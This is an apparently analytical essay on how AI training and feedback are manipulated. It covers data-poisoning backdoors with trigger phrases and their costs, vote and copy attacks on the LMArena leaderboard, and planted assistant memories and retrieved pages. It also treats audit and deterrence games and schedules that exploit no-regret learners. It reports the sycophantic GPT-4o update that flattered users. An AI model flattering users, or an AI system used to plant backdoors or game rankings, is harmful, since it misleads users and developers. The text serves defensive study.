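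The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Suppose that placing one poisoned document costs $10 and that 250 documents are enough to poison the smallest model. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, poisoning the largest model would take about 5,400 documents and cost $54,000. If the number of documents needed is instead the same for both models, poisoning either one costs $2,500. Larger models tend to have more users, so the cost per person reached then falls as the model grows. With a million users, it would be a quarter of a cent. A document on the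 public web can also end up in several companies' training data, in which case attacking a second model might cost nothing extra. But each new trigger or claim would presumably need its own documents.

The real price may be lower than $10. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images, for about $60, or 0.15 cents for each of 40,000 images. But Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the backdoor study, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into a training set at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. If so, knowing that 250 documents are enough helps an attacker less than it first appears to.

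Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for harder behaviours or for models well above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would survive the further training that a commercial model receives. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

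*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an attack that trains models to answer someone called Michael in German. Clean data could make this attack stronger. The model Qwen3-8B learned almost nothing from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, while Gemma 3 4B gave the planted response 92% of the time after training on 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones. But the attack failed when the poisoned examples were too diluted. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum seems to depend on how many examples the model processes in each training step. With 128 per step, the effect of 500 poisoned examples weakened once the training set exceeded 64,000 examples, the point at which each step contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the success of a different fine-tuning attack depended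 on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

A developer therefore can't rely on the size of a dataset for protection, but "250 documents" is no universal price either.

### Moving a model up a public ranking

False votes can also target the rankings that help people choose a model. On a site such as LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a score to each model with the same formula that RLHF uses to score answers. The learner here is the ranking algorithm, so a false vote changes the published order but not the models. Developers have a motive to cheat because rankings affect publicity, investment and sales.

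In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added simulated votes to about 100,000 real votes from LMArena, covering 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 simulated votes, or 2% of the total, moved many of the models up two or three places. With up to 10,000, 23 models could climb more than ten places, and eight from outside the top five could enter it.

An attacker doesn't even need to vote on the model it wants to promote. Suppose three models, A, B and C, have met 100 times in each pairing:

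| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 52–48 |
| A against C | A wins 70–30 |
| B against C | B wins 68–32 |

When every pair has met equally often, the formula ranks models by total wins. B has 120 wins, A has 118 and C has 62. If an attacker switches three votes from B to C, B drops to 117 and A takes first place, although B still beats A head to head.

Adding entries can have the same effect. If someone submits two copies of C under new names that perform exactly as C does, A gains 140 wins and B gains 136. A then leads 258 to 256, even though every vote is honest. A third method is to choose prompts that suit the favoured model and again vote honestly. One model in the study rose from 33rd to 18th place after the researchers added contests in Hungarian, its best language.

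| Method | Limit in the study | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| False votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Favourable prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts | both limits | 45 places |

False votes raise a model by the most places when many rivals have slightly higher scores, because a small rise in score then carries it past many of them. One such model rose from 41st to 21st. Models in second to fourth place are harder to move, partly because they have already been in more contests. However, a rise from fourth to first is probably worth more commercially to a developer than one from 41st to 21st.

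Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, because the number of false votes needed to raise a model by a given amount grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, as Fleisig and colleagues found. At one minute per vote, 2,000 votes take about 33 hours. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, and casting 2% of that number, or 100,000 votes, would take nearly 1,700 hours. Honest voters judge the same models the attacker is targeting, so their votes offset false ones. In the backdoor experiments, the clean documents did not contain the trigger phrase, which may be why adding more of them made so little difference.

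These figures come from replaying stored votes. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to move a live ranking. Real sites also try to detect bots. The main results for false votes assume that the attacker can identify the unnamed models that wrote the two answers. In a separate test, guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most of the open models and 40–50% of the time for three proprietary ones, compared with 25% by chance.

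Fleisig and colleagues also tried a scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by models that beat many others. It cut the largest rise from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. The change therefore prevents the largest gains but leaves small ones available to almost everyone. Bot detection does not stop added copies or favourable prompts, because real people cast those votes sincerely.

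### Who attacks in practice, and what they change

Real campaigns against AI systems can target a model's training, an assistant's memory of one user, or its *retrieval* of web pages while answering. Only attacks on training manipulate learning, because planted memories and web pages leave the model unchanged.

Companies that try to manipulate AI assistants mostly want the assistants to recommend them. In early 2026, Microsoft counted 50 prompts from 31 companies, all of which targeted the assistants' memory. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole paragraphs of advertising. The count includes all the attempts Microsoft found, whether or not they succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and some of the tricks had stopped working on Microsoft's assistant,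 Copilot. Microsoft looked only at links in email traffic, so the total number of attempts is unknown.

Other companies try to influence AI answers by publishing web pages for the systems to retrieve. The trade publication Search Engine Journal relays an example from *The Atlantic*. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms and ranks itself first in all of them. ChatGPT recommended Shopify to people who wanted to open an online shop and cited those lists as evidence. In another case, a marketing agency put a page about itself on its website for AI systems to read, and ChatGPT was citing it within 48 hours. Both practices are closer to advertising than to fraud, because anyone can read the pages and see who wrote them. Google nevertheless says its rules against search spam also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

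Protest groups, by contrast, target training. Many of their members object to companies that train AI on creative work without permission, and they hope to discourage the practice by making the models unreliable. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some discuss flooding the web with false text, and that artists use tools such as Nightshade, which alters images so that models learn the wrong things from them. TechRadar notes that large commercial models are hard to poison because AI companies filter their data, but that specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be more exposed because they learn from narrower datasets.

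The protesters' best-known success seems to have involved retrieval instead. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. For a time, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the story to users who asked whether the president was dead. Search summaries are based on pages retrieved at the time of the search, and the error has since disappeared, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the posts. No other outlet's account is available to confirm the details.

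Making a whole model worse is also a harder task than planting one behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text in which they had corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ and measured how much worse each model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, roughly followed

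$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the data. The damage depends on the poisoned share, so a fixed number of false pages does less harm as the training set grows. If $a$ were 1, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage to about a tenth. If $a$ were 2, the value that the simplest theory predicts, it would cut the damage to about a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Protesters who want to degrade commercial models in general would therefore need a large and growing volume of false text, whereas a group that wanted one strange response to one rare phrase might need only a few hundred pages.

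None of these reports shows that a company or protest group has changed a commercial model through its training. Part of the reason may be that attacks on memory and retrieval produce results sooner. A marketer who publishes a page can check within days whether an assistant cites it. One who plants false votes or documents may have to wait months for a new model, and can't be sure the developer used them. But a falsehood that gets into a model's training is harder to remove than a web page.

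### Ratings that mislead without an attacker

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of user ratings making a commercial model worse, and it involved no attacker. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The reward based on users' votes was one of several changes in the update, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

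OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on standard evaluations, and no evaluation that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted that result over the testers. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they could easily share the bias that had entered the training. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

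Because sincere votes can have this effect, real attacks are harder to recognise. If a model starts to favour a certain kind of answer after an update, the developer can't conclude from this alone that anyone manipulated the votes.

Users' comments during conversations have similar biases. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations and found that the prompts before a user's praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would train the model to comply with such requests, even though those users had not coordinated and may never have thought about training.

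Ignoring users altogether would also discard useful information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about. Without seeing the complaint, a large model fixed 70% of the problems and a small one 26%. With the complaint, they fixed 89% and 53%. An AI system graded these repairs, and its grades agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain. Complaints also helped in similar tests with deliberately damaged answers, where the agreement was much better. The models revised single answers rather than training on the complaints, but the results suggest that users notice errors that models miss.

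A developer who used an AI judge to filter out false corrections would also discard many of the honest ones that make feedback worth collecting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested something close to this on real cases in which only the answer revised with the user's help had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

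## Attack and defence as a game with audits and penalties

A developer who doubts some of its feedback can check a sample and penalise people whose submissions turn out to be false, rather than discard all of it. Attackers will adapt to that policy, and the developer can anticipate how. Researchers built early models of this kind of contest for spam filters. Spammers evade a filter rather than poison its training data, but they weigh costs against gains just as buyers of fake votes do.

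### Filters that anticipate the spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a spam filter scores each email by how much more often its words occur in spam than in ordinary mail. A spammer disguises a message by adding innocent words. Each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit, and a message that gets through raises it by 20. The spammer therefore adds at most about 20 words, and leaves the message unchanged if that many would not hide it.

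On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when nobody had altered them and all 481 once the spammer had added the most useful words. A second filter, designed to account for such changes, missed only 93. For each incoming email, it identified the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that email, and counted their probabilities towards the chance that the email was spam. This filter was given the spammer's exact costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

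In another version, the two sides kept playing, and the contest never settled. Words the spammer had used began to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, have the learner commit first. It fixes a filter with parameters $w$, and the sender studies the filter and produces the mail $D(w)$ that suits the sender best. If $L$ is the learner's loss, the learner chooses

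$$w^* = \arg\min_w L\bigl(w, D(w)\bigr).$$

When both sides move at once, the learner can only pick the best filter for the mail it expects. In the Stackelberg model, the learner moves first, so it can also choose a filter for its effect on the sender, even if a different filter would suit the resulting mail better. The simultaneous model is reliable only if the game has a single equilibrium and the sender cannot probe the filter beforehand. The Stackelberg model requires neither condition, but it still assumes that the sender responds rationally.

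Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on old emails and tested them on later ones. The filters based on game theory did better than ordinary ones on three of four collections. The fourth covered only a few months, so the mail had probably changed little. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. Compared with a filter designed for simultaneous moves, it was better in 16 and worse in 14. Anticipating the sender seems to have mattered much more for spam than the order of moves, though the order matters more once the defender has to pay for audits.

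### How much auditing deters an attack

Suppose a platform audits a randomly chosen share $q$ of submissions, and an audit exposes a false one with probability $d$, the detection rate. An attack costs $c$ whether or not it works. An exposed attacker gains nothing and pays a fine $F$, and any other attacker gains $G$. The expected profit is

$$(1-qd)\,G - qd\,F - c = (G-c) - qd\,(G+F),$$

so an attack does not pay if

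$$q \ge \frac{G-c}{d\,(G+F)}.$$

Take $G = 100$, $c = 10$ and $d = 0.9$. With a fine of 200, the platform has to audit $90/(0.9 \times 300)$, or one in three submissions. Without a fine, it has to audit all of them.

| Fine | Share of submissions to audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | all |
| 50 | two in three |
| 200 | one in three |
| 800 | one in nine |

Without a fine, auditing every submission is barely enough to deter an attacker. If audits detected 80% of false submissions, an attacker would still earn 10 on average from each false submission, and no amount of auditing alone would deter the attack.

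Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, prove the equivalent condition for a firm that scores applicants who may fake their qualifications. Their version accounts for what the applicant could achieve honestly. If the attacker in the example could earn the same 100 by improving its product at a cost of 55, faking would save only 45, and auditing one submission in six would be enough. A platform can therefore reduce its audits by making it cheaper to succeed honestly.

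Attackers may also have several ways to cheat, such as fake votes and fake written complaints, and a platform must make all of them unprofitable to deter cheating. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when attackers have different but overlapping sets of methods, finding the best way to divide a fixed number of inspections is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. If the platform pays for each inspection instead of having a fixed number, the deterrence problem can be solved efficiently.

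Because $q$ and $d$ enter the formula as a product, making checks more accurate can substitute for making more of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The book recommends improving the detection rate with automated checks, which cost almost nothing to repeat, before hiring more auditors. The risk of being caught would accumulate in the same way for an account that keeps casting false votes, but not for an attacker who abandons each account after one vote.

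### Anonymous accounts and deposits

For free, anonymous accounts $F$ is zero, so the audit condition demands that the platform check practically everything. A refundable deposit gives the platform something to take. Solving the condition for the fine gives the deposit it needs:

$$F \ge \frac{G-c}{qd} - G.$$

A platform that audits one submission in ten needs a deposit of 900, nine times what the attacker stands to gain. The deposit must also grow with the amount of feedback an account can supply. If one deposit of 200 covers ten attacks that cost 100 and gain 1,000 in total, the platform must audit five out of every six accounts, even if it cancels all ten gains whenever it catches the account's owner.

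Audits sometimes penalize honest people, so an enormous deposit would expose them to large losses even though it would, in theory, make audits almost unnecessary. Suppose an audit wrongly rejects 2% of honest submissions. With a deposit of 200 and audits of one submission in three, an honest contributor loses an average of 1.33 per submission. With a deposit of 800 and audits of one in nine, fewer honest people are penalized, but the average loss rises to 1.78. Someone who earns a dollar per submission would leave in either case.

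Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm which does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the highest penalty it can impose and very few audits, while a planner who counts that harm would choose milder penalties and more audits. Both should audit just enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile, because more auditing would only add false accusations.

Deposits therefore make more sense for contributors who earn a substantial amount per submission, as in some networks that pay for training updates, than for people who click a thumbs-up button, because hardly anyone would deposit 200 dollars to rate a chatbot's answer.

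Attackers also differ in how much they have to lose. If the platform audits one submission in three, the owner of an established account worth 200 stops attacking, but the owner of a throwaway account continues. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a platform with a single audit rate for everyone will often do best to deter attackers with more to lose and tolerate those with less. In that case, some remaining fraud does not mean the audits have failed.

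### Why auditors stop auditing

If an audit policy deters all attacks, the platform no longer has a reason to audit. Suppose each audit costs the platform 9, each undetected false submission does damage of 200, and the fines go to someone else. With a detection rate of 90%, auditing a false submission prevents damage of 180 on average. Auditing is therefore worthwhile only if at least 5% of submissions are false. If everyone is honest, the platform saves money by stopping. Once it stops, an attack earns 90, so attackers return and the platform has to start auditing again.

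This game has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides randomise and each makes the other indifferent between its options. It has no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one action. In the mixed equilibrium, the platform audits one submission in three, which gives attackers zero expected profit. 5% of submissions are false, and at that rate the platform gains nothing by auditing more or less.

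If the fine then rises to 800, the platform reduces its audits to one in nine, but the share of false submissions stays at 5% because it depends only on the platform's own costs and detection rate. Tsebelis (1989) made this kind of argument about speeding drivers and the police in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as a risk that, like the weather, does not respond to what one does.

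A platform can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate in advance and maintaining that rate even when it finds nothing. The table shows the platform's expected cost per submission, including audits and damage.

| | Fine of 200 | Fine of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 10 | 10 |
| Commitment to the deterring rate | 3 | 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium with a fine of 200, the platform spends 3 on audits and loses 7 to undetected attacks. If it commits to auditing slightly more than one submission in three, it still spends about 3, but the attacks stop. The higher fine saves money only for a platform that can commit.

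*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who acts as a Stackelberg leader, announcing a strategy and being bound by it. In practice the platform needs some way to bind itself, perhaps a published audit rate with an automatic random draw, or a contract with an outside auditor. It should announce the rate, because a secret rate deters people only to the extent that they believe in it, but it should not announce which submissions it will check.

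Committing to an enforcement policy in advance is not always worth the loss of flexibility. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider an enforcer who can repair harm afterwards and can therefore let offenders move first, then match its efforts to the amount of offending. Whether this is better than committing first depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. A platform that can delete false votes before the next training run faces a similar choice.

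Researchers also dispute the claim that fines make no difference without commitment. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, but that rewarding law-abiding people reduces offending more reliably. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the problem with a model of finite populations whose behaviour evolves. The paradox depends on auditors doing fewer audits as soon as penalties rise, which a platform with a fixed audit budget might not do.

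Another remedy is to pay auditors for what they catch. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one language model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and loses a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good one. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of good answers is

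$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

If both costs are 1, a reward of 10 gives 82% good answers and a reward of 100 gives 98%. But models that learn gradually may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues use a third algorithm, a bandit learner, to keep adjusting the rewards during training. In tests of a seven-billion-parameter model on programming problems, this cut hallucinations (wrong programs presented as solutions) by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. On a separate programming test, the reduction was 32% compared with fixed rewards. No outside attacker took part, so the experiment supports adaptive rewards but does not show that they would withstand deliberate manipulation.

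### Cost thresholds in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange updates to the model instead of the data. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that jointly train a detector for falsified safety messages, such as a made-up position or speed. The attacker controls some of the vehicles and alters 10% of the genuine messages in their training data to resemble falsified ones, but keeps their "benign" label. The detector then learns to accept similar falsified messages. The defence relabels or removes benign-labelled messages with suspicious features.

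The attacker decides whether to attack while the defender decides whether to run the defence, and neither sees the other's choice. The outcome depends on the cost of attacking, the cost of defending, and how often the attack succeeds with and without the defence. For example, the attack might succeed 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, with both costs measured on the same scale as these success rates.

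| Attack cost | Defence cost | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | below 0.6 | attack and defence |
| below 0.8 | above 0.6 | attack without defence |
| above 0.8 | any | neither |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | below 0.6 | both sides randomise |

If an attack costs 0.5 and the defence costs 0.15, the attacker attacks with probability 0.15/0.6 = 25%, and the defender defends with probability (0.8 − 0.5)/0.6 = 50%.

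By the formulas of Sagduyu and colleagues, a good defence makes attacks less frequent but cannot end them, although they conclude that it moves the game towards no attack. Attacks stop entirely only when an attacker would lose by attacking an undefended system, and the defence does not change what the attacker gains there. The reason is again that the defender cannot commit to a strategy. If it could commit to defending slightly more than half the time, the attacks in this example would stop and its expected loss would fall from 0.2 to about 0.075.

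### When a defender should randomise

Audits need random selection. If a platform checked every third vote, a seller who noticed the pattern would place its fake votes between the checked ones. It is less obvious that a defender should also randomise between two filters or learning rules, especially if one is better.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found that how often a defender should use each of two filters depends on the attack. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker crafts a single input to fool the filter that the defender uses more often. The attack fails only if the defender draws the other filter and the two filters disagree about the input. The defender should therefore use each filter half the time, whatever their accuracy. If the filters disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the attack then succeeds with probability $1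 - \Delta/2$.

That often gives little protection. Two filters that each make errors on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. More accurate filters agree more often, so they protect each other less. Vorobeychik and Li treat this as a limit of looking only at targeted attacks, not as a reason to choose bad filters.

In an *indiscriminate* attack, such as a mass mailing, the attacker cannot pick individual inputs. Randomising then mostly means using the worse filter part of the time, so the defender should usually use the better one. The main exception is when the better filter is also considerably easier to attack. If the same reasoning carries over to feedback, a platform has more reason to randomise against a seller who plants one claim than against people who spread false text everywhere.

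### Attackers who do not weigh the costs

The audit condition works only if attackers compare gains with losses and the platform can estimate both fairly well. A protester who wants to spoil a model may value success at 1,000 without receiving any money. Even with a deposit of 200, the platform would have to audit 11 in 12 submissions to deter the protester. If the protester welcomes exposure as publicity, the required rate is even higher.

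Attackers who underestimate the audit rate cause a different problem. In the original example, someone who believes that the platform audits one submission in ten expects to earn 63 and therefore attacks, although the true rate of one in three leaves no profit. The audits catch 30% of such attacks but deter none.

When the learner does not know an attacker's payoffs, it can treat the contest as a *Bayesian game*, in which players assign probabilities to the types of opponent they may face (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019, *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*). Suppose 5% of submissions come from potential attackers, of whom four in five value success at 100 and one in five at 1,000. Auditing one submission in three deters only the first group, and the second does an average of 1.40 in undetected damage per submission received. Deterring both groups would add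 5.25 per submission to the cost of audits, so the platform should tolerate the remaining attacks unless each does more than 750 in damage.

A platform could learn the right audit rate by trying several. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed rate shrinks to zero, but their guarantee assumes new attackers in every round. Attackers who stay for many rounds could behave well for a while to bring the audit rate down. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but lists noisy verification, where the checks themselves make errors, as an open problem.

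Many security researchers would avoid guessing at an attacker's motives. Vorobeychik explains in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a developer can instead train a model against the most damaging changes within some limit. This method has also worked when the attacker was not trying to maximise the model's errors. Keeping a filter secret is no substitute for this training, since Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed filter from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it from its decisions.

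Economists can reply that worst-case models are too pessimistic and leave out deterrence. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster's profit is not simply the email provider's loss, and their worst-case filter lost 48 comparisons to their best Stackelberg filter and won 9. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter by an inspection theorist, also questions models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because both sides want to avoid false alarms and the inspected party can choose to obey the rules. A fine has no purpose in a model where the attacker will attack regardless. Worst-case caution can also lead a developer to throw away useful complaints along with false ones.

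The economist's case is strong for sellers, who can calculate, but weak for protesters. Brückner and Scheffer themselves warn that a learner that relies on the equilibrium of the simultaneous game may do arbitrarily badly if an opponent departs from it. It is probably sensible to limit the damage first and then audit. If a corruption-tolerant learner reduces the gain from an attack from 100 to 40, the platform with a fine of 200 can deter sellers by auditing one submission in seven instead of one in three. The same limit also reduces the damage done by people whom no fine would deter.

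## How an opponent exploits the way a learner adapts

Audits and fines deter people from submitting false information. An opponent can also steer a learner with genuine behaviour, because the learner treats that behaviour as feedback. An auditor would have no reason to reject the ratings of the restaurant that gives away dishes in its first month. A strategic player who plans its moves around a learner's update rule is called an *optimizer*. The optimizer and the learner play many rounds. In each round, both choose an action, and each receives a payoff that depends on the two actions. The optimizer buys no fakes and risks no fine, so it gains from manipulation whenever changing its behaviour over time earns it more than the best fixed policy.

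### What a fixed policy can earn

Consider a restaurant and a platform that decides in each round whether to recommend it. The restaurant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Platform recommends | Platform does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Good meals** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Cheap meals** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the restaurant commits to serving good meals a fraction $p$ of the time, the platform's expected payoff from recommending it is $2p-1$, so the platform recommends it when $p$ is at least 0.5. The restaurant then earns $2-p$ per round, so its best policy is $p = 0.5$, which earns 1.5.

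That figure is the *Stackelberg value* $V$, the most an optimizer can earn by committing to a fixed policy to which the other player responds as well as it can. If $\alpha$ is the optimizer's policy (a probability for each of its actions), $BR(\alpha)$ the set of the learner's best responses to it and $u_O$ the optimizer's payoff, then

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\; \max_{b \in BR(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b).$$

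When several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes the learner picks the one the optimizer prefers. $V$ is never lower than the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. If the restaurant and the platform chose at the same time, the platform would expect cheap meals and recommend nothing, and the restaurant would earn 0.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can earn an average of at least $V-\varepsilon$ per round against any no-regret learner, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, given enough rounds. The optimizer doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs. The theorem assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

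The optimizer gets this payoff by adjusting its policy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly best for the learner. If the restaurant serves good meals 60% of the time, the platform gives up 0.2 on average in each round it withholds its recommendation. The bound that Hartline derives for exponential weights limits the platform's total regret over a million rounds to at most about 3,300. The platform can therefore withhold its recommendation in at most about 16,700 rounds, or 1.7% of them. The restaurant earns 1.4 in nearly all the others.

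Suppose the restaurant serves good meals for 500 rounds and cheap ones for the next 500. A platform that relies on its overall experience keeps recommending the restaurant, because the total benefit climbs to 500 and returns to zero only at the end. The restaurant earns 500 in the first half and 1,000 in the second, an average of 1.5 per round. This is exactly $V$, the same as it would have earned by choosing between good and cheap meals at random throughout.

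Deng and colleagues showed that when the learner has only two actions, no schedule earns the optimizer more than $V$ per round in the long run. The same limit applies in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. In these games, a no-regret learner earns at least as much as the best fixed reply to the optimizer's average behavior, which leaves the optimizer at most $V$. But few feedback problems are constant-sum. For example, a platform and a good seller both gain when a customer is happy.

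### How three actions make exploitation possible

With three actions, a no-regret learner can do much worse. The following game is adapted from one in a proof by Deng and colleagues. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets 2, its best payoff, when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. No fixed policy achieves this. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the learner can respond with Left or Right, and neither gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. So $V = 0$.

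The learner now chooses, in each round, the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The game goes as follows, ignoring ties, which affect only a round or two.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Left's total at the end | Mid's total | Right's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
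| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

In the first 500 rounds, the optimizer drives Mid's total far below zero. When it switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best action and would earn 1 in every round, but its total takes another 500 rounds to recover. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds of Bottom, and the learner then plays Right, whose total has stayed at zero, until the end. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, although no fixed policy could earn it more than 0. It gives up nothing in the first 500 rounds, because it earns 0 in those as well.

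The learner has no regret. It gained 50 from Left in the first phase, lost 50 in the next and earned nothing afterwards, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450. A developer who monitored only regret would conclude that the algorithm was working perfectly.

Deng and colleagues call a learner *mean-based* if it almost never plays an action whose total is well below another's. More exactly, the chance of playing an action is at most $\gamma$ whenever its total is more than $\gamma T$ below that of some other action, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, and several other standard algorithms are mean-based, and the optimizer can use the same schedule against all of them. Because exponential weights picks actions at random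 and shifts gradually towards the action with the highest total, the optimizer loses some payoff around each switch, but the loss per round becomes negligible in a long game.

The optimizer can plan so far ahead because the totals almost completely determine what a mean-based learner does next, and each of the optimizer's moves shifts them by a known amount. Finding the best schedule is like plotting a route across a map with regions marked Left, Mid and Right, where the optimizer's payoff depends on the region it is crossing. Deng and colleagues proved that the best route gives the optimizer the highest payoff it can achieve with a schedule fixed in advance, but left open how to compute that route in general. A 2018 paper by Braverman and colleagues had already shown that, in auctions, a seller can take the full value of the goods from a mean-based bidder, leaving the bidder with no net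 gain.

### Why low swap regret prevents it

*Swap regret* reveals the problem that ordinary regret missed, because it allows a different replacement for each action. With $u_t$ and $a_t$ as in the formula for regret, the swap regret per round is

$$S_n = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(\pi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action and may leave some actions as they are. In the example, the best rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Mid. That would have earned the learner 1 more in each of 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

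A *no-swap-regret* learner drives $S_n$ to zero whatever the optimizer does, and this protects the learner. To see why, we can group the rounds by the learner's action and average the optimizer's conduct in each group. If the learner's action were not a best response to that average, replacing it throughout the group would bring a gain, so the learner would have swap regret. The learner's action is therefore a best response to the group's average in all but a negligible share of rounds. By the definition of $V$, the optimizer cannot earn more than $V$ per round in such a group, so its overall average cannot exceed $V$.

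In the three-action game, the optimizer's total profit cannot exceed twice the learner's total swap regret. Whenever the learner plays Right, the optimizer earns 2 with Bottom and loses 2 with Top, while the learner would gain 1 against Bottom and lose 1 against Top by switching to Mid. The schedule above reaches the limit, with a profit of 900 and a swap regret of 450.

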